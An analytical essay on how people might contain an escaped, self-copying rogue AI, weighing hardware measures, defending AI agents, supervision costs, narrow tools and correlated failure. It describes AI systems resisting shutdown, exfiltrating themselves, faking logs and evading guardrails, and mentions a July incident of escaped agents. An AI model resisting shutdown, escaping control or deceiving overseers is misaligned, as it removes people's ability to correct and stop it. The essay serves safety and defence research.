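Gruetzemacher sorts hostile AIs into four groups, based on how capable they are and how deeply they have established themselves. Hardware measures look promising against two of these groups.

A "nuisance rogue" resists shutdown but lacks the ability or access to get far. Its operator can turn off the machines.

People may also be able to stop a much more capable AI just after it escapes, in what Gruetzemacher calls the "self-exfiltration window". At that point, the AI still depends on computers that people can identify and hasn't yet set up spare copies. Cutting power, isolating networks and suspending cloud accounts could all work if people acted soon enough. Nobody knows how long the window would last. In July, 12 days passed between the agents' escape and OpenAI's decision to block the test, and an AI trying to copy itself might have succeeded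 in far fewer.

Hardware measures alone are unlikely to remove a swarm of modestly capable agents that copy themselves across cloud servers and personal devices. Chip licences could stop the copies that need specialised chips, but the others would keep running on machines that nobody can switch off all at once. Defenders would have to clean up those machines one by one, though they might not need an especially powerful AI to do it.

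The worst case is a highly capable AI that has spread widely, prepared for a shutdown and started resisting. People could slow it down by disrupting the internet, which would also do them great harm, but they would have no reliable way to find every copy. Plausibly, only another AI could keep up with it. But the failure of other measures wouldn't make a defending AI any more likely to succeed.

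## Must the defending AI be as capable as the rogue one?

How capable the defending AI must be probably depends on the job. A much weaker system may be able to analyse the rogue AI's logs, or secure machines before the rogue AI reaches them. Chasing it from one machine to the next is harder, and might require a defending AI that is nearly as capable. A more capable defending AI would do more damage if it also went rogue, so defenders have a good reason to use the weakest system that can do the job.

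### Why a weaker defender might lose

Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, describe a rogue AI as a new kind of threat that could think at least as well as a person and act with the speed and reach of software. Writing from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, they worry that military planning is far too slow. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. An AI intruder can use a stolen password in seconds, while a company's security staff need minutes to change it.

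A rogue AI might also attack in new ways that a weaker AI, having learned from past attacks, might not recognise. Generous and colleagues point out that AI systems can combine ideas from distant fields and explore approaches that people have overlooked. Their examples come mostly from science, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. They knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority.

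The opponent can also adapt. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), one AI agent defended a simulated company network while another attacked it. The defender changed all the users' passwords but left the factory password on the monitoring system. The attacker got into that system and read an administrator's new password in a record of the defender's commands. Both agents ran on the same model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, so equal ability doesn't guarantee a successful defence.

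### The strategy-stealing assumption

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) sets out conditions under which humans could compete with misaligned AI. He assumes that a group of humans with help from aligned AI systems and roughly similar resources, such as money and computing power, could match any strategy a misaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, and gain about as much influence.

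The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move and then follow the same strategy. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have such a strategy.

If Christiano's assumption holds, neither side has an advantage in skill, so their relative resources decide the outcome. If people and their aligned AI systems control 99% of the world's resources and a rogue AI controls 1%, the people should end up with about 99% of the influence over the future.

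That would be a good result in a long competition, but it wouldn't end an emergency. The rogue AI would still have its 1%, which might be enough to cause enormous harm. Defenders with a weaker AI also can't rely on the assumption, because their AI may be unable to carry out the rogue AI's strategies at all.

Christiano discusses several ways in which the assumption could fail:

- People may not know how to build capable AI that does what they want. They would then have no aligned AI to use the strategies.
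- Humans are fragile. A rogue AI could fight in ways that make the Earth unlivable, and people couldn't copy that strategy and survive. He hopes that aligned AI could, at worst, keep people in some form of storage until the conflict ended.
- People care about the present as well as the distant future. An AI that cares only about the distant future can put more of its resources into gaining influence over it. He thinks this would give the AI a one-time advantage.
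- People may hand resources to a misaligned AI because it seems a good idea at the time. Christiano added this one in the discussion below his post.

Human fragility is probably the most serious exception for emergency defence. A rogue AI could threaten a hospital's power supply, for example, and the defenders would gain nothing by threatening the AI in return.

In the same discussion, the researcher Wei Dai also objected that an AI that accepts human correction has to respect some human mistakes, which a misaligned AI can exploit. People may also fail to understand a complex or subtle strategy, so they can't tell their own AI to use it. Dai concluded that keeping an AI open to correction is in basic tension with letting it compete.

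Christiano replied that he had in mind broad instructions, more like "make me money, and then make sure that I remain in control" than narrow orders such as "start a car company". The AI would work out what its users would want if they understood the situation, so they wouldn't have to understand each step. Dai suspected him of relying on narrow instructions when arguing that the AI was safe and on broad ones when arguing that it could compete. Christiano doubted that any such switch hid an important problem.

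Dai's objection seems stronger in an emergency. Suppose the defending AI asks permission to wipe 5,000 servers at once, for reasons its supervisors can't follow. They may lose their chance to stop the rogue AI if they refuse, but if they approve without understanding, they are no longer really supervising the defending AI. A broad instruction avoids the delay of asking permission, but it gives the defending AI the freedom that makes a second failure dangerous.

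### Why defenders might need less

A rogue AI that has just escaped has only the machines it has taken over. People own nearly all the rest, so they could run many more copies of a defending AI than the rogue AI could run of itself. They would have to stop using some of those machines for other work.

More copies can make up for unreliability. If an AI system succeeds at a task one time in ten, and the attempts are independent, at least one of ten copies will succeed about 65% of the time. But a thousand copies of a system that can't recognise an attack may all miss it.

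Defenders can also take away the rogue AI's access to power, networks and accounts without having to outthink it. A long random password will keep out a very capable AI as well as a weak one, unless somebody tells the AI the password or leaves it in a file.

The security consultancy NCC Group adds that defenders can use the most capable models more easily than attackers can, because attackers have to hide what they are doing. This is a good argument about human criminals but a much weaker one about a rogue AI, which may itself be one of the most capable models.

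Preparation is probably the defenders' biggest advantage. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, spent two weeks using leading models to look for configuration mistakes in a test version of its own research platform. Its staff found and fixed several real problems. They weren't facing an intruder, so a slower or less capable model could have done some of the same work given more time.

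Recognising an attack or a flaw may also be easier for a language model than inventing an attack. In *Cybersecurity AI* (October 2025), Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argued that these models are better at spotting patterns they have learned than at producing something unusual. Models have become much better at attacking since then.

### The attacker needs only one opening

The usual reply is that a defender has to close every opening because an attacker needs only one. Suppose a network has 100 possible openings and defenders have a 99% chance of closing each one. If these chances are independent, the probability of closing all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37%. With 1,000 openings, it falls to about 0.004%.

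Balassone and colleagues summarise other reasons researchers have given for expecting attackers to have the advantage. Repairs cost more and take longer than attacks, especially in places such as hospitals. Attackers can keep trying after they fail, whereas defenders have to keep services running. Defenders also have to obey the law, which limits what they can do on other people's computers.

But the odds can also favour the defenders. After getting in, an intruder usually has to take many more steps, and any of them might raise an alarm. If an attack has 32 steps and each has a 5% chance of raising an alarm, the intruder has about a 19% chance (0.95^32) of finishing unnoticed. The defenders need to detect only one step, provided that somebody responds to the alarm in time.

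Both calculations assume the chances are independent, which is often wrong. A hundred machines with the same software will often have the same flaw, so one repair can secure them all and one new attack can defeat them all.

### What a tenfold slowdown costs

Supervision makes a defending AI safer but slower. For example, a rogue AI might take one minute per step, while the defending AI takes ten because a person or another AI system checks its work.

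If the job is to inspect 1,000 machines, one unsupervised copy needs 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours, while one supervised copy needs 10,000 minutes, or nearly seven days. Ten supervised copies inspecting 100 machines each finish in 1,000 minutes. So if each copy needs the same computing power, defenders can make up for the slowdown completely by using ten times as much computing power. If people do the checking, defenders also need ten times as many people as they would to supervise one copy.

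This works because no inspection depends on any other. To follow an intruder, though, the defending AI must search the first machine to learn which password the intruder stole, then find out where the intruder used it, then search the next machine. If the trail has 32 steps, an unsupervised AI can follow it in 32 minutes, but a supervised one needs 320. Extra copies don't help because each step requires the result of the one before.

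Most jobs contain both kinds of work. Let *s* be the share of the work that has to happen in sequence, and *n* the number of supervised copies. Compared with one unsupervised copy, the time they need is:

10 × (*s* + (1 − *s*) / *n*)

Defenders need *n* = (1 − *s*) / (0.1 − *s*) copies to finish as quickly as the unsupervised copy. This is a version of Amdahl's law.

| Share of work in sequence | Supervised copies needed |
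|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 9% | 91 |
| 10% or more | No number is enough |

If even a tenth of the work has to happen in sequence, no realistic amount of computing power makes up for a tenfold slowdown. Defenders would need still more copies of their AI if the rogue AI also ran several copies of itself.

Defenders could reduce the slowdown from checking an AI's steps by checking only the dangerous ones. For example, they might require approval for deleting a file but not for reading a log. If one step in ten takes ten minutes because it needs a check, and the other nine take a minute each, ten steps take 19 minutes, compared with 100 if every step is checked. That is about twice as long as an unsupervised AI would take. But this approach saves much less time when most steps are dangerous, as they might be in removing a rogue AI.

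### Contests between attacking and defending agents

Researchers have begun to test these arguments by having AI agents attack and defend the same systems. Balassone and colleagues ran 23 matches, each 15 minutes long, between two teams that both used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each team had an attacking agent, a defending agent and an identical vulnerable machine. The defenders had full administrator access to their own machine, while the attackers knew only the network address of the other team's machine.

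Defending agents fixed at least one flaw in 54.3% of cases, while attacking agents broke in 28.3% of the time, a statistically significant difference. But fixing one flaw does little to defend a machine if another remains open or if the repair stops the machine from working. The defenders fixed a flaw and kept every service running in only 23.9% of cases. In 15.2% of cases, they did both and no attacker broke in.

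Neither of those stricter rates differed significantly from the attackers' 28.3%, but with only 46 results for each side, the test could easily have missed a real difference. The time limit probably also helped the defenders, because an attack with many stages might take longer than 15 minutes, and a real rogue AI would have no such deadline. However, the defenders received their vulnerable machines at the start of the match and had no time to prepare.

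*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) reports a similar pattern in 20-minute matches between different models. The models succeeded in only 20–40% of the challenges and did even worse on defense.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used larger networks and gave the defenders more of an advantage. Claude Opus 4.6 attacked each network, first with no defender and then with an AI defender that knew the network's layout and had its passwords. In the two harder scenarios, the defender also started 30 minutes before the attacker.

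They tried two models as defenders: Opus 4.6 itself and alias2-mini, a smaller model that an organisation can run on its own computers. On the two simpler networks, the attacker's aim was to capture "flags", pieces of data hidden on the machines. These were the results when the defenders could protect every machine:

| Network | No defender | Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|
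| 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags lost | None lost | None lost |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags lost | None lost | None lost |
| Company network | 11 of 13 machines lost in about 4 hours | 6 lost in about 12 hours | 11 lost in under 5 hours |
| Two linked organisations | 16 machines lost in about 48 hours | None lost in about 7 hours | None lost in under 5 hours |

The first two rows are good evidence that the defender doesn't have to be as capable as the attacker. Alias2-mini captured no flags when it attacked networks of this kind, but it defended against an Opus 4.6 attacker as well as Opus 4.6 did. On the smaller network, a single central defender secured all six machines within three minutes, whereas the attacker needed 29 minutes to capture its first flag when there was no defender.

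These tests counted only the flags the attacker captured. On the 30-machine network, the defenders won by making every server unreachable, which would also have kept out legitimate users. A company might accept that for an hour during an emergency, but Balassone and colleagues would have counted it as a failed defence.

The same network shows why a single unprotected opening is a problem. When a defending agent protected only one of ten web servers, the attacker used the same flaw to enter through the other nine and still captured 18 flags. An agent guarding a database that the attacker never reached made no difference.

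The company network is the best evidence that the defending AI must be as capable as the rogue one. As the defender, Opus 4.6 tripled the time the attacker needed, though it still lost control of the network. The smaller model noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes, compared with about two hours for Opus 4.6, but it changed none of the users' passwords. After four hours, it locked itself out of its machine by turning off password logins before setting up another way to connect. Its instructions had been written for Opus 4.6, so better ones might have helped.

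The result in the last row is less impressive than it looks. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues explain that strong passwords and limits on login attempts provided most of the protection when alias2-mini was defending. The model had put its firewall rules on its own machine instead of the ones under attack. Without a defender, the attack took about 48 hours over several sessions, and the attacker gained only three machines in the first session, which lasted just over four hours. Losing no machines in under five hours with alias2-mini defending isn't clearly better than that.

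The researchers ran each defended version of the two harder scenarios only once. Most of them work for Alias Robotics, which develops the software that ran the agents, and others work for the company that supplied those scenarios. The experiment shows that a weaker defender can sometimes succeed, but not how often.

Detection may also be harder than these contests suggest. Security Today (2026) reports that the company Simbian tested 11 models on finding attacks in realistic security records, and none passed. Opus 4.6 did best, finding an average of 46% of the evidence for each type of attacker activity. A defending AI must find an intruder before removing it, though it can secure machines without detecting anyone.

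### Tests with nobody defending

AISI tests how well models can attack simulated networks. One of its networks, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines, and a full attack takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement in attacks of this kind. But the test networks had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quotes AISI as saying it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could break into well-defended systems. AISI planned to add defences to later tests.

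So these results reveal a good deal about what a rogue AI might do to a neglected network, but little about how capable a defending AI would have to be to stop it. They are still useful for comparing models, including GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Hugging Face used to analyse the July intrusion.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Opus 4.6, released in February. On simulated networks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI considers the network comparison weaker because there were fewer networks than tasks. Through most of 2025, the gap between open-weight and closed models had been six to ten months.

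The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) similarly judged GLM-5.2 about equal in general ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier.

A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. The April models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were a big advance on those from February, and AISI warned that it couldn't predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would match that advance. Later in July, AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it was significantly behind the most recent leading models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

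The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that GLM-5.2 completed an average of 11 of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones", compared with 17 for Kimi K3 and 28.5 for the leading American models. AISI and CAISI had turned off the American models' safeguards to measure the most the models could do.

### Would a weaker model be enough for removal?

GLM-5.2 was good enough for the analysis at Hugging Face, even though the attacking agents ran on more advanced models. But people removed the agents, so the case doesn't show whether GLM-5.2 could have removed them.

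A weaker model might be able to remove a rogue AI from machines whose owners have given the model full access. On the simulated company network, alias2-mini removed unauthorised accounts and a hidden malicious program left by an earlier intruder, which Opus 4.6 failed to do. But nothing was defending that program. A rogue AI might notice the search, change the passwords and move to another machine.

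Removal is also harder for the defenders because they have to find every copy. If a rogue AI has 1,000 copies and the defending AI has a 99% chance of finding each one, it will miss ten on average, and any one of those could start spreading again.

The defending AI would have to break into machines whose owners have not given permission, and GLM-5.2 looks too weak for that. The Decoder reports that GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in exploiting 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's software. The leading American models averaged 76.2% and gained full control in 20 of the 41 tasks, while GLM-5.2 never gained full control. In separate tests, Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that GLM-5.2 often completed the early stages of an attack but solved none of the challenges in one set.

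More computing power might not make up for a defending AI's lower capability. Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, so running many copies could make success more likely. But GLM-5.2 tended to stall about a third of the way through, and a hundred copies might all stall in the same place.

A rogue AI might also fix the security flaws on a machine after taking it over, to keep others out. A weaker defending AI would then have to break into a computer that a more capable system had secured. Defenders could avoid this by asking the owner for access or getting a court order. The AI could then be much less capable, but defenders would have to get access this way for every machine, and the rogue AI could keep moving between machines while they waited.

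## Could narrow or restricted AI systems contain a general one?

Narrow or restricted AI systems could probably contain a rogue AI on machines whose owners cooperate. They can already find and repair software flaws, and can raise alarms or cut a computer off from its network. They are much less likely to be able to chase a capable AI across other people's machines. A system that does this has to choose its own targets and change its methods as it goes, so it would keep few of the limits meant to make it safe.

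### Three kinds of limit

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) identify three properties of an AI agent: intelligence (the ability to acquire and use knowledge), affordances (the actions it can take in the world), and goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes to others). They argue that removing any one of the three would prevent most kinds of loss of control.

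Designers can therefore limit an AI's skill, its permissions, or its goals and independence. A system can have one of these limits without the others:

| System | Skill | Permissions | Goals and independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | Narrow | Can steer and brake | Acts alone |
| GLM-5.2 at Hugging Face | General | Could read logs and report | Did tasks that staff gave it |
| Scientist AI (proposed) | General | Could answer questions | None |
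| Hunter/killer AI (proposed) | At least broad hacking skill | Could enter and change other people's machines | Would act alone |

All three limits are matters of degree, and people can undo them by accident. For example, a language model trained only to predict text has no goals. But if a program repeatedly gives it a goal and carries out whatever it writes, the model and the program together behave like an agent, so whether an AI has goals depends partly on the software around it.

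### Digital vermin

Vermeer calls both of the systems he considers "tool AI", meaning narrow models whose agency people have removed or restricted. One of these, digital vermin, would copy itself from machine to machine and keep the processors busy with useless calculations, to deprive the rogue AI of computing power. His RAND colleague Edward Geist originally imagined digital organisms that "went feral" and escaped from simulations onto real computers. In Vermeer's version, people would release them deliberately wherever the rogue AI was spreading.

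Suppose a rogue AI and a hospital's appointment system share a computer that divides its time equally among programs. Each gets half the time. If digital vermin then start 98 copies of themselves, each gets only 1%, so the vermin take as much time from the hospital's system as from the rogue AI.

The big advantage of vermin is that they don't have to understand the rogue AI or even recognise it. They would need hacking skill, and they would have to modify themselves quickly enough to survive on unfamiliar systems and avoid the rogue AI's countermeasures. Vermeer is unsure that they could, because a sufficiently capable rogue AI might delete them. He also assumes that the rogue AI hasn't already protected its machines against them.

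Ideally, vermin would have a kill switch so that people could remove them after the crisis. Vermeer treats this as optional. In a catastrophe, people might care more about hindering the rogue AI than about cleaning up afterwards, and the rogue AI might find the switch and use it to delete the vermin. Defenders could make the switch respond only to a secret key, but every copy would contain the code that checks the key, so the rogue AI could capture copies and search that code for a mistake.

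Self-modification can also disable a kill switch. Suppose there are a million vermin, and one in 10,000 has changed in a way that breaks its kill switch. When people send the order to stop, the 100 copies that don't respond to it survive. If they double every hour, there will be more than a million again within 14 hours. Some earlier self-spreading programs that people wrote to clean up infected computers also caused trouble, even though they didn't evolve.

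Vermin therefore don't fit Vermeer's definition of tool AI very well. Their purpose is narrow, but they could go almost anywhere, and nobody could be sure what they would turn into.

### Hunter/killer AI

A hunter/killer AI would find and remove the rogue AI's copies, so if it worked, it would do much less damage to ordinary programs. It would need the same hacking skill as digital vermin, and it would also have to defeat an adaptive opponent with considerable computing power. Finally, Vermeer says it must remain under human control or be "effectively aligned with humans".

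He thinks the hunter would have an important advantage in computing power. The rogue AI would probably have to steal computing power from many devices and fight their defences, while the hunter could have whole data centres set aside for it. If capability depends mainly on computing power, this advantage might make up for the restrictions that keep the hunter under control.

The defenders can easily lose this advantage, however, if the rogue AI takes over data centres or if people switch them all off to stop it. Extra computing power also does little for work that has to happen in sequence, such as following an intruder from one machine to the next.

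Vermeer's main doubt, as mentioned earlier, is whether a hunter could be strong enough to win and still be under reliable human control. The reasoning is roughly this:

1. The rogue AI doesn't wait for permission, and it changes its methods when they stop working.
2. A hunter that has to wait for permission, or that can't use certain methods, will probably lose.
3. So defenders would have to give the hunter about as much independence as the rogue AI has.
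4. People can't reliably control a system with that much independence.

Vermeer considers pairing the hunter AI with a guardrail AI that checks its actions, but he worries that the checks would restrict the hunter too much for it to compete with the rogue AI.

The argument is weakest at the third step, because independence comes in degrees. Defenders could let the hunter decide how to search a machine but not which networks to enter. They could also run it only in their own data centres and have it work on other machines remotely, without copying itself onto them. People could then stop it by cutting the power to a few known buildings. But the hunter would need a working internet connection, so restricting the internet afterwards, as Vermeer suggests, would cut it off from its target.

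The argument is also about control, not alignment. A hunter whose goals reliably matched people's could be very independent without being dangerous. But nobody knows how to guarantee that match, and people who did might have been able to prevent the rogue AI.

*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) argues that fully autonomous AI agents that plan and carry out cyber operations could lead to catastrophe, and that researchers have paid too little attention to the risk of losing control of them. The paper recommends defensive AI as one of the protections against these agents. But a hunter/killer AI built by a military would itself be one of them, so the kind of defensive AI people choose matters a great deal.

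### An AI that only answers questions

The "Scientist AI" that Bengio and colleagues propose would have no goals and would take no actions beyond answering questions. It would combine a world model, which produces theories to explain the available evidence, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to output an estimated probability that a given answer is true.

The system would weight each theory in proportion to how well it predicts the evidence, multiplied by a simplicity factor that halves with each extra bit of information needed to state the theory. Bengio and colleagues use this to argue that the system is unlikely to develop a hidden agenda. Ten extra bits of instructions for pursuing a secret goal would make a theory 2^10, or 1,024, times less likely before any evidence is considered, and a real agenda would probably need many more bits. They accept that this danger needs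 more research.

The system would then average over the plausible theories instead of picking one. Suppose a hunter/killer AI wants to delete an unfamiliar program from 400 hospital computers:

| Theory | Probability | Chance that deletion does serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| The program is a copy of the rogue AI | 70% | 1% |
| The program monitors patients | 30% | 90% |

Suppose one theory has a 70% chance of being right and implies that an action carries a 1% risk, while another has a 30% chance and implies a 90% risk. The overall risk is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.9, or about 28%. A system that acted on the likelier theory alone would estimate the risk at 1% and go ahead. Bengio and colleagues propose that the Scientist AI block any action whose estimated risk is above a threshold that people have chosen.

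But an emergency makes it harder to choose the threshold, because doing nothing is also dangerous. Suppose that if the program is the rogue AI, leaving it alone has a 50% chance of doing equally serious harm. The risk of inaction is then 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%, so deleting the program is safer, even though a 28% risk would normally be far too high. A guardrail meant for emergencies would therefore have to compare the proposed action with the alternatives, including waiting.

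If a rogue AI escaped and faked logs, a working Scientist AI could help investigators read them, because its design treats "someone wrote this" and "this is true" as separate claims. This would have helped with the misleading logs at Hugging Face. A Scientist AI could also predict what the rogue AI might do next. Bengio and colleagues want it to suggest scientific experiments that would rule out the most theories, and the same method could suggest which machine to inspect next.

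However, it couldn't remove anything. It would also keep no memory between questions, since a lasting memory might let it develop goals. Investigators could include the evidence so far in each new question, but Bengio and colleagues warn that feeding the system's answers and new observations back into it could turn it into an agent. Someone could also repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to reach a goal, and have a program carry out the answers.

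In an emergency, defenders would be strongly tempted to let an advisory system act without human approval. If the system can identify the command most likely to stop the rogue AI, but a person takes ten minutes to approve each command, somebody will suggest removing the approval step. That would turn the system into an agent, even though nobody had tested it as one.

Using a Scientist AI to supervise a hunter also requires a very capable Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues say that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it guards, or the AI may find a way around it. If the hunter has to match the rogue AI, the guardrail does too, so defenders couldn't rely on a small, simple one. Building such a capable guardrail is still less worrying than building a second hunter, because the guardrail would have no goals.

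A full Scientist AI was still a research plan when Bengio and colleagues published their proposal. Researchers had tried the underlying methods only on specialised problems, where the theories were short enough for networks much smaller than the leading models to generate. As a short-term substitute, they propose adapting existing language models to act as guardrails. These models learn by imitating people, so they might also imitate people's tendency to pursue goals of their own.

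They accept that an AI without goals may not be enough, and that "a safe agentic ASI may be necessary to defend humanity against a rogue system", where ASI means an AI more intelligent than humans. They want to use the Scientist AI to find out whether anyone can build such an agent safely. That research might take years, so it would have to begin long before an emergency.

### Many specialised services

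Another way to avoid a single powerful agent is to divide its work. Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that AI could eventually do practically everything people want without one system that does it all. Developers would build many services, each for a particular task, and combine them as needed. Some might be agents, but with small, well-defined jobs.

Defenders could use this approach against a rogue AI. One service would sort warnings, another would work out what a suspicious program does, and others would write and test repairs. People would decide which repairs to install. No service would need access to everything, and engineers could test each one separately. Hugging Face's response in July was a simple version of this approach.

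Services can also learn quickly from one another's mistakes. Drexler's example is self-driving cars, which send their experience to a central developer, who improves the software and tests it before releasing it to every car. If there are *N* copies of a system, and the developer promptly corrects each new kind of error, any one copy has at most a 1 in *N* chance of encountering that error.

With 10,000 copies of an intrusion detector, that would mean a 1 in 10,000 chance for each network. But this works for cars because road hazards aren't coordinated. A rogue AI could save a new trick until it was ready to use it on all 10,000 networks at once, and the correction would come too late for all of them.

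The services also need a coordinator. People may be too slow for this, but an AI coordinator would need to understand the whole situation, direct all the other services and pursue the goal of defeating the rogue AI. It would then be quite similar to the general agent that defenders were trying to avoid. Drexler says that designers can lose the separation between the parts of a system, and that having ways to control AI doesn't rule out accidents or abuse. He claims only that services would reduce the problem of controlling general AI agents, not solve it.

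He also expected powerful services to exist before anyone built a dangerous general agent. In that case, defenders would already have many strong tools when the rogue AI appeared. If the rogue AI came first, they would have to build the services during the crisis or rely on the ones they had.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

The best evidence about what narrow defensive AI can do comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that the American defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025. *SoK* (2026), an academic review, explains that teams had to build fully autonomous systems that used language models to find and repair flaws in real open-source software. The task was narrow, but the systems had a great deal of independence. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, says the rules strictly prohibited human interaction.

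For the final, in August 2025, the organisers planted 70 flaws in software with 54 million lines of code. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives these combined results for all seven teams:

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 54 of 70 (77%) |
| Planted flaws repaired | 43 of 70 (61%) |
| Real flaws found that nobody had planted | 18 |
| Average time to a repair | 45 minutes |
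| Total spending on computing and language models | $359,000 |

DARPA has also announced higher success rates of 86% for finding planted flaws and 68% for repairing them, up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. These percentages match 54 and 43 flaws out of 63, so the agency may have left seven flaws out of the calculation. Either way, the systems had improved a lot since the semifinal.

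They did less well on the real flaws. DARPA says the teams repaired 11 of the 18, and all 11 were in Java software. They repaired none of the six flaws in C software, which is a serious gap because much basic software is written in C, including the core of most operating systems.

DARPA also advertises an average cost of about $152 per successful task. But teams could succeed by proving that a flaw existed or assessing a reported flaw, as well as by repairing one, and several teams could succeed on the same flaw. Dividing the total spending by the 54 different flaws that the teams repaired (43 planted and 11 real) gives a cost of about $6,600 per flaw. This is still cheap compared with a serious break-in, and a single team would have spent less.

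Cybersecurity Dive reports that DARPA offered the finalists $1.4 million in bonuses for using the systems on critically important software after the competition. The teams had found 83 more flaws by the time the bonus programme ended in March 2026.

These results are encouraging for defenders who have time to prepare, but less so for an emergency. The seven teams together left 27 of the planted flaws unrepaired, and a capable rogue AI might need only one. A repair also protects nobody until people install it. Writing one in forty-five minutes is impressive, but the owners of millions of machines might take weeks to install it. Even a perfect repair doesn't remove a rogue AI already inside a machine.

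The systems were also less narrow than they look. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* says that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave every team $50,000 in access to their language models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*, the third-placed team, Theori, relied mainly on Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini, which are all general models. The team's leader said the system would still work without its non-AI parts.

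The competition is strong evidence that people can get useful work out of general AI by giving it a narrow job, but it isn't evidence that narrow skill is enough for that work. If the models inside such a system were misaligned, its limited task would protect people only as long as its permissions also stopped the models from doing anything else.

### The updating problem

Defenders might still prefer a small detector that can recognise a rogue AI and do nothing else. But a detector that never changes will go out of date, since the rogue AI can change its behaviour.

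Suppose a detector recognises 95% of the rogue AI's methods, and the rogue AI replaces a tenth of its methods each week with ones the detector can't recognise. After *w* weeks, the detector recognises 0.95 × 0.9^*w* of them, which is about 62% after four weeks and 33% after ten.

Defenders can update the detector, but they should test each new version. If testing takes four weeks, each version will recognise only about 62% of the rogue AI's methods on release. Testing less would raise that figure, but defenders would then be relying on a system they hadn't checked properly. The figure assumes an invented rate of change, and a real rogue AI might change its methods much more slowly or all at once. Defenders face this trade-off between safety and accuracy whatever the rate.

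A small detector may be unable to recognise a subtle attack no matter how many examples engineers give it, so they might have to replace the model inside it with a more capable one. The obvious choice would be the newest general model, especially if the rogue AI is about as capable as that model. After enough updates, the detector would therefore contain a general AI, even though its task would still be narrow. That model would also be the one people have studied least, and it would probably come from the same methods that produced the rogue AI.

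Bengio and colleagues mention distillation as a possible compromise, in which engineers use a general model to train a smaller one for a particular task. They could then deploy the smaller model and keep the general one in a laboratory. This would keep the detector's skill narrow, although the smaller model might learn the general model's faults along with its abilities.

Some defences hardly need updating. A computer that runs only programs on an approved list can block the rogue AI without recognising it. To get around this, the rogue AI would have to misuse an approved program or alter the list. The restriction is inconvenient for people who want to install new software, but they might accept it at a power station.

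Tight permissions also make updates less dangerous. If a detector can only read logs and raise alarms, a bad new version may miss an attack or waste people's time, but it can't delete anything. Defenders could reasonably update such a detector after a few hours of testing, but require much longer testing for a system that can shut down machines.

### Which jobs need general ability?

The six jobs that a defending AI might do call for different combinations of skill and permissions:

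| Job | Could a narrow tool do it? | Permissions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reading logs | Yes for familiar patterns, but faked or unfamiliar evidence seems to need general ability | Reading only |
| Detecting intrusions | Yes for known methods, as long as people keep it up to date | Reading and raising alarms |
| Patching flaws | Often, though the best systems in 2025 used general models | Changing software |
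| Isolating machines | Yes, once somebody has identified the right machine | Cutting off services that people may need |
| Taking computing power from the rogue AI | Perhaps, against an AI that can't adapt quickly | Entering other people's machines and spreading |
| Pursuing and deleting the rogue AI | Yes for known copies on machines whose owners agree; otherwise it seems to need general ability | Entering and changing other people's machines |

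General ability and dangerous permissions don't always go together. Reading faked logs may take a very capable AI, but that AI doesn't need permission to change anything. A simple tool can isolate a machine, though isolating the wrong one can do a lot of harm. Defenders can therefore use a general model for the analysis and a simple tool for the action, with a person deciding whether to act.

This arrangement fails when the rogue AI moves between machines faster than people can make decisions. Pursuing it then seems to require general ability, wide permissions and independence, which means giving up all three limits. Defenders can reduce the need for this kind of pursuit, though they probably can't eliminate it. Each owner who grants them access in advance adds one more machine where a narrow tool might be enough.

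## Would a second AI system share the flaw of the first?

A second AI system might share the first one's flaw, and the risk grows with how much the two have in common. If a training method has produced one rogue AI, the method may be faulty, and other systems trained with it may be misaligned too. A defending AI from a different company would probably be safer, though leading models are more alike than their brand names suggest. Even without the same flaw, a defending AI might protect the rogue AI from being shut down, or the rogue AI might trick it or take it over.

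### What two systems can have in common

Correlated failure is the failure of several systems from one shared cause, so that one failure makes the others more likely. AI systems can share a cause in several ways:

- They run on the same weights, the numbers a model learns during training. They are then copies of one model, and copies tend to do the same thing in the same situation.
- They learned from the same data. Most language models learn from much the same public text.
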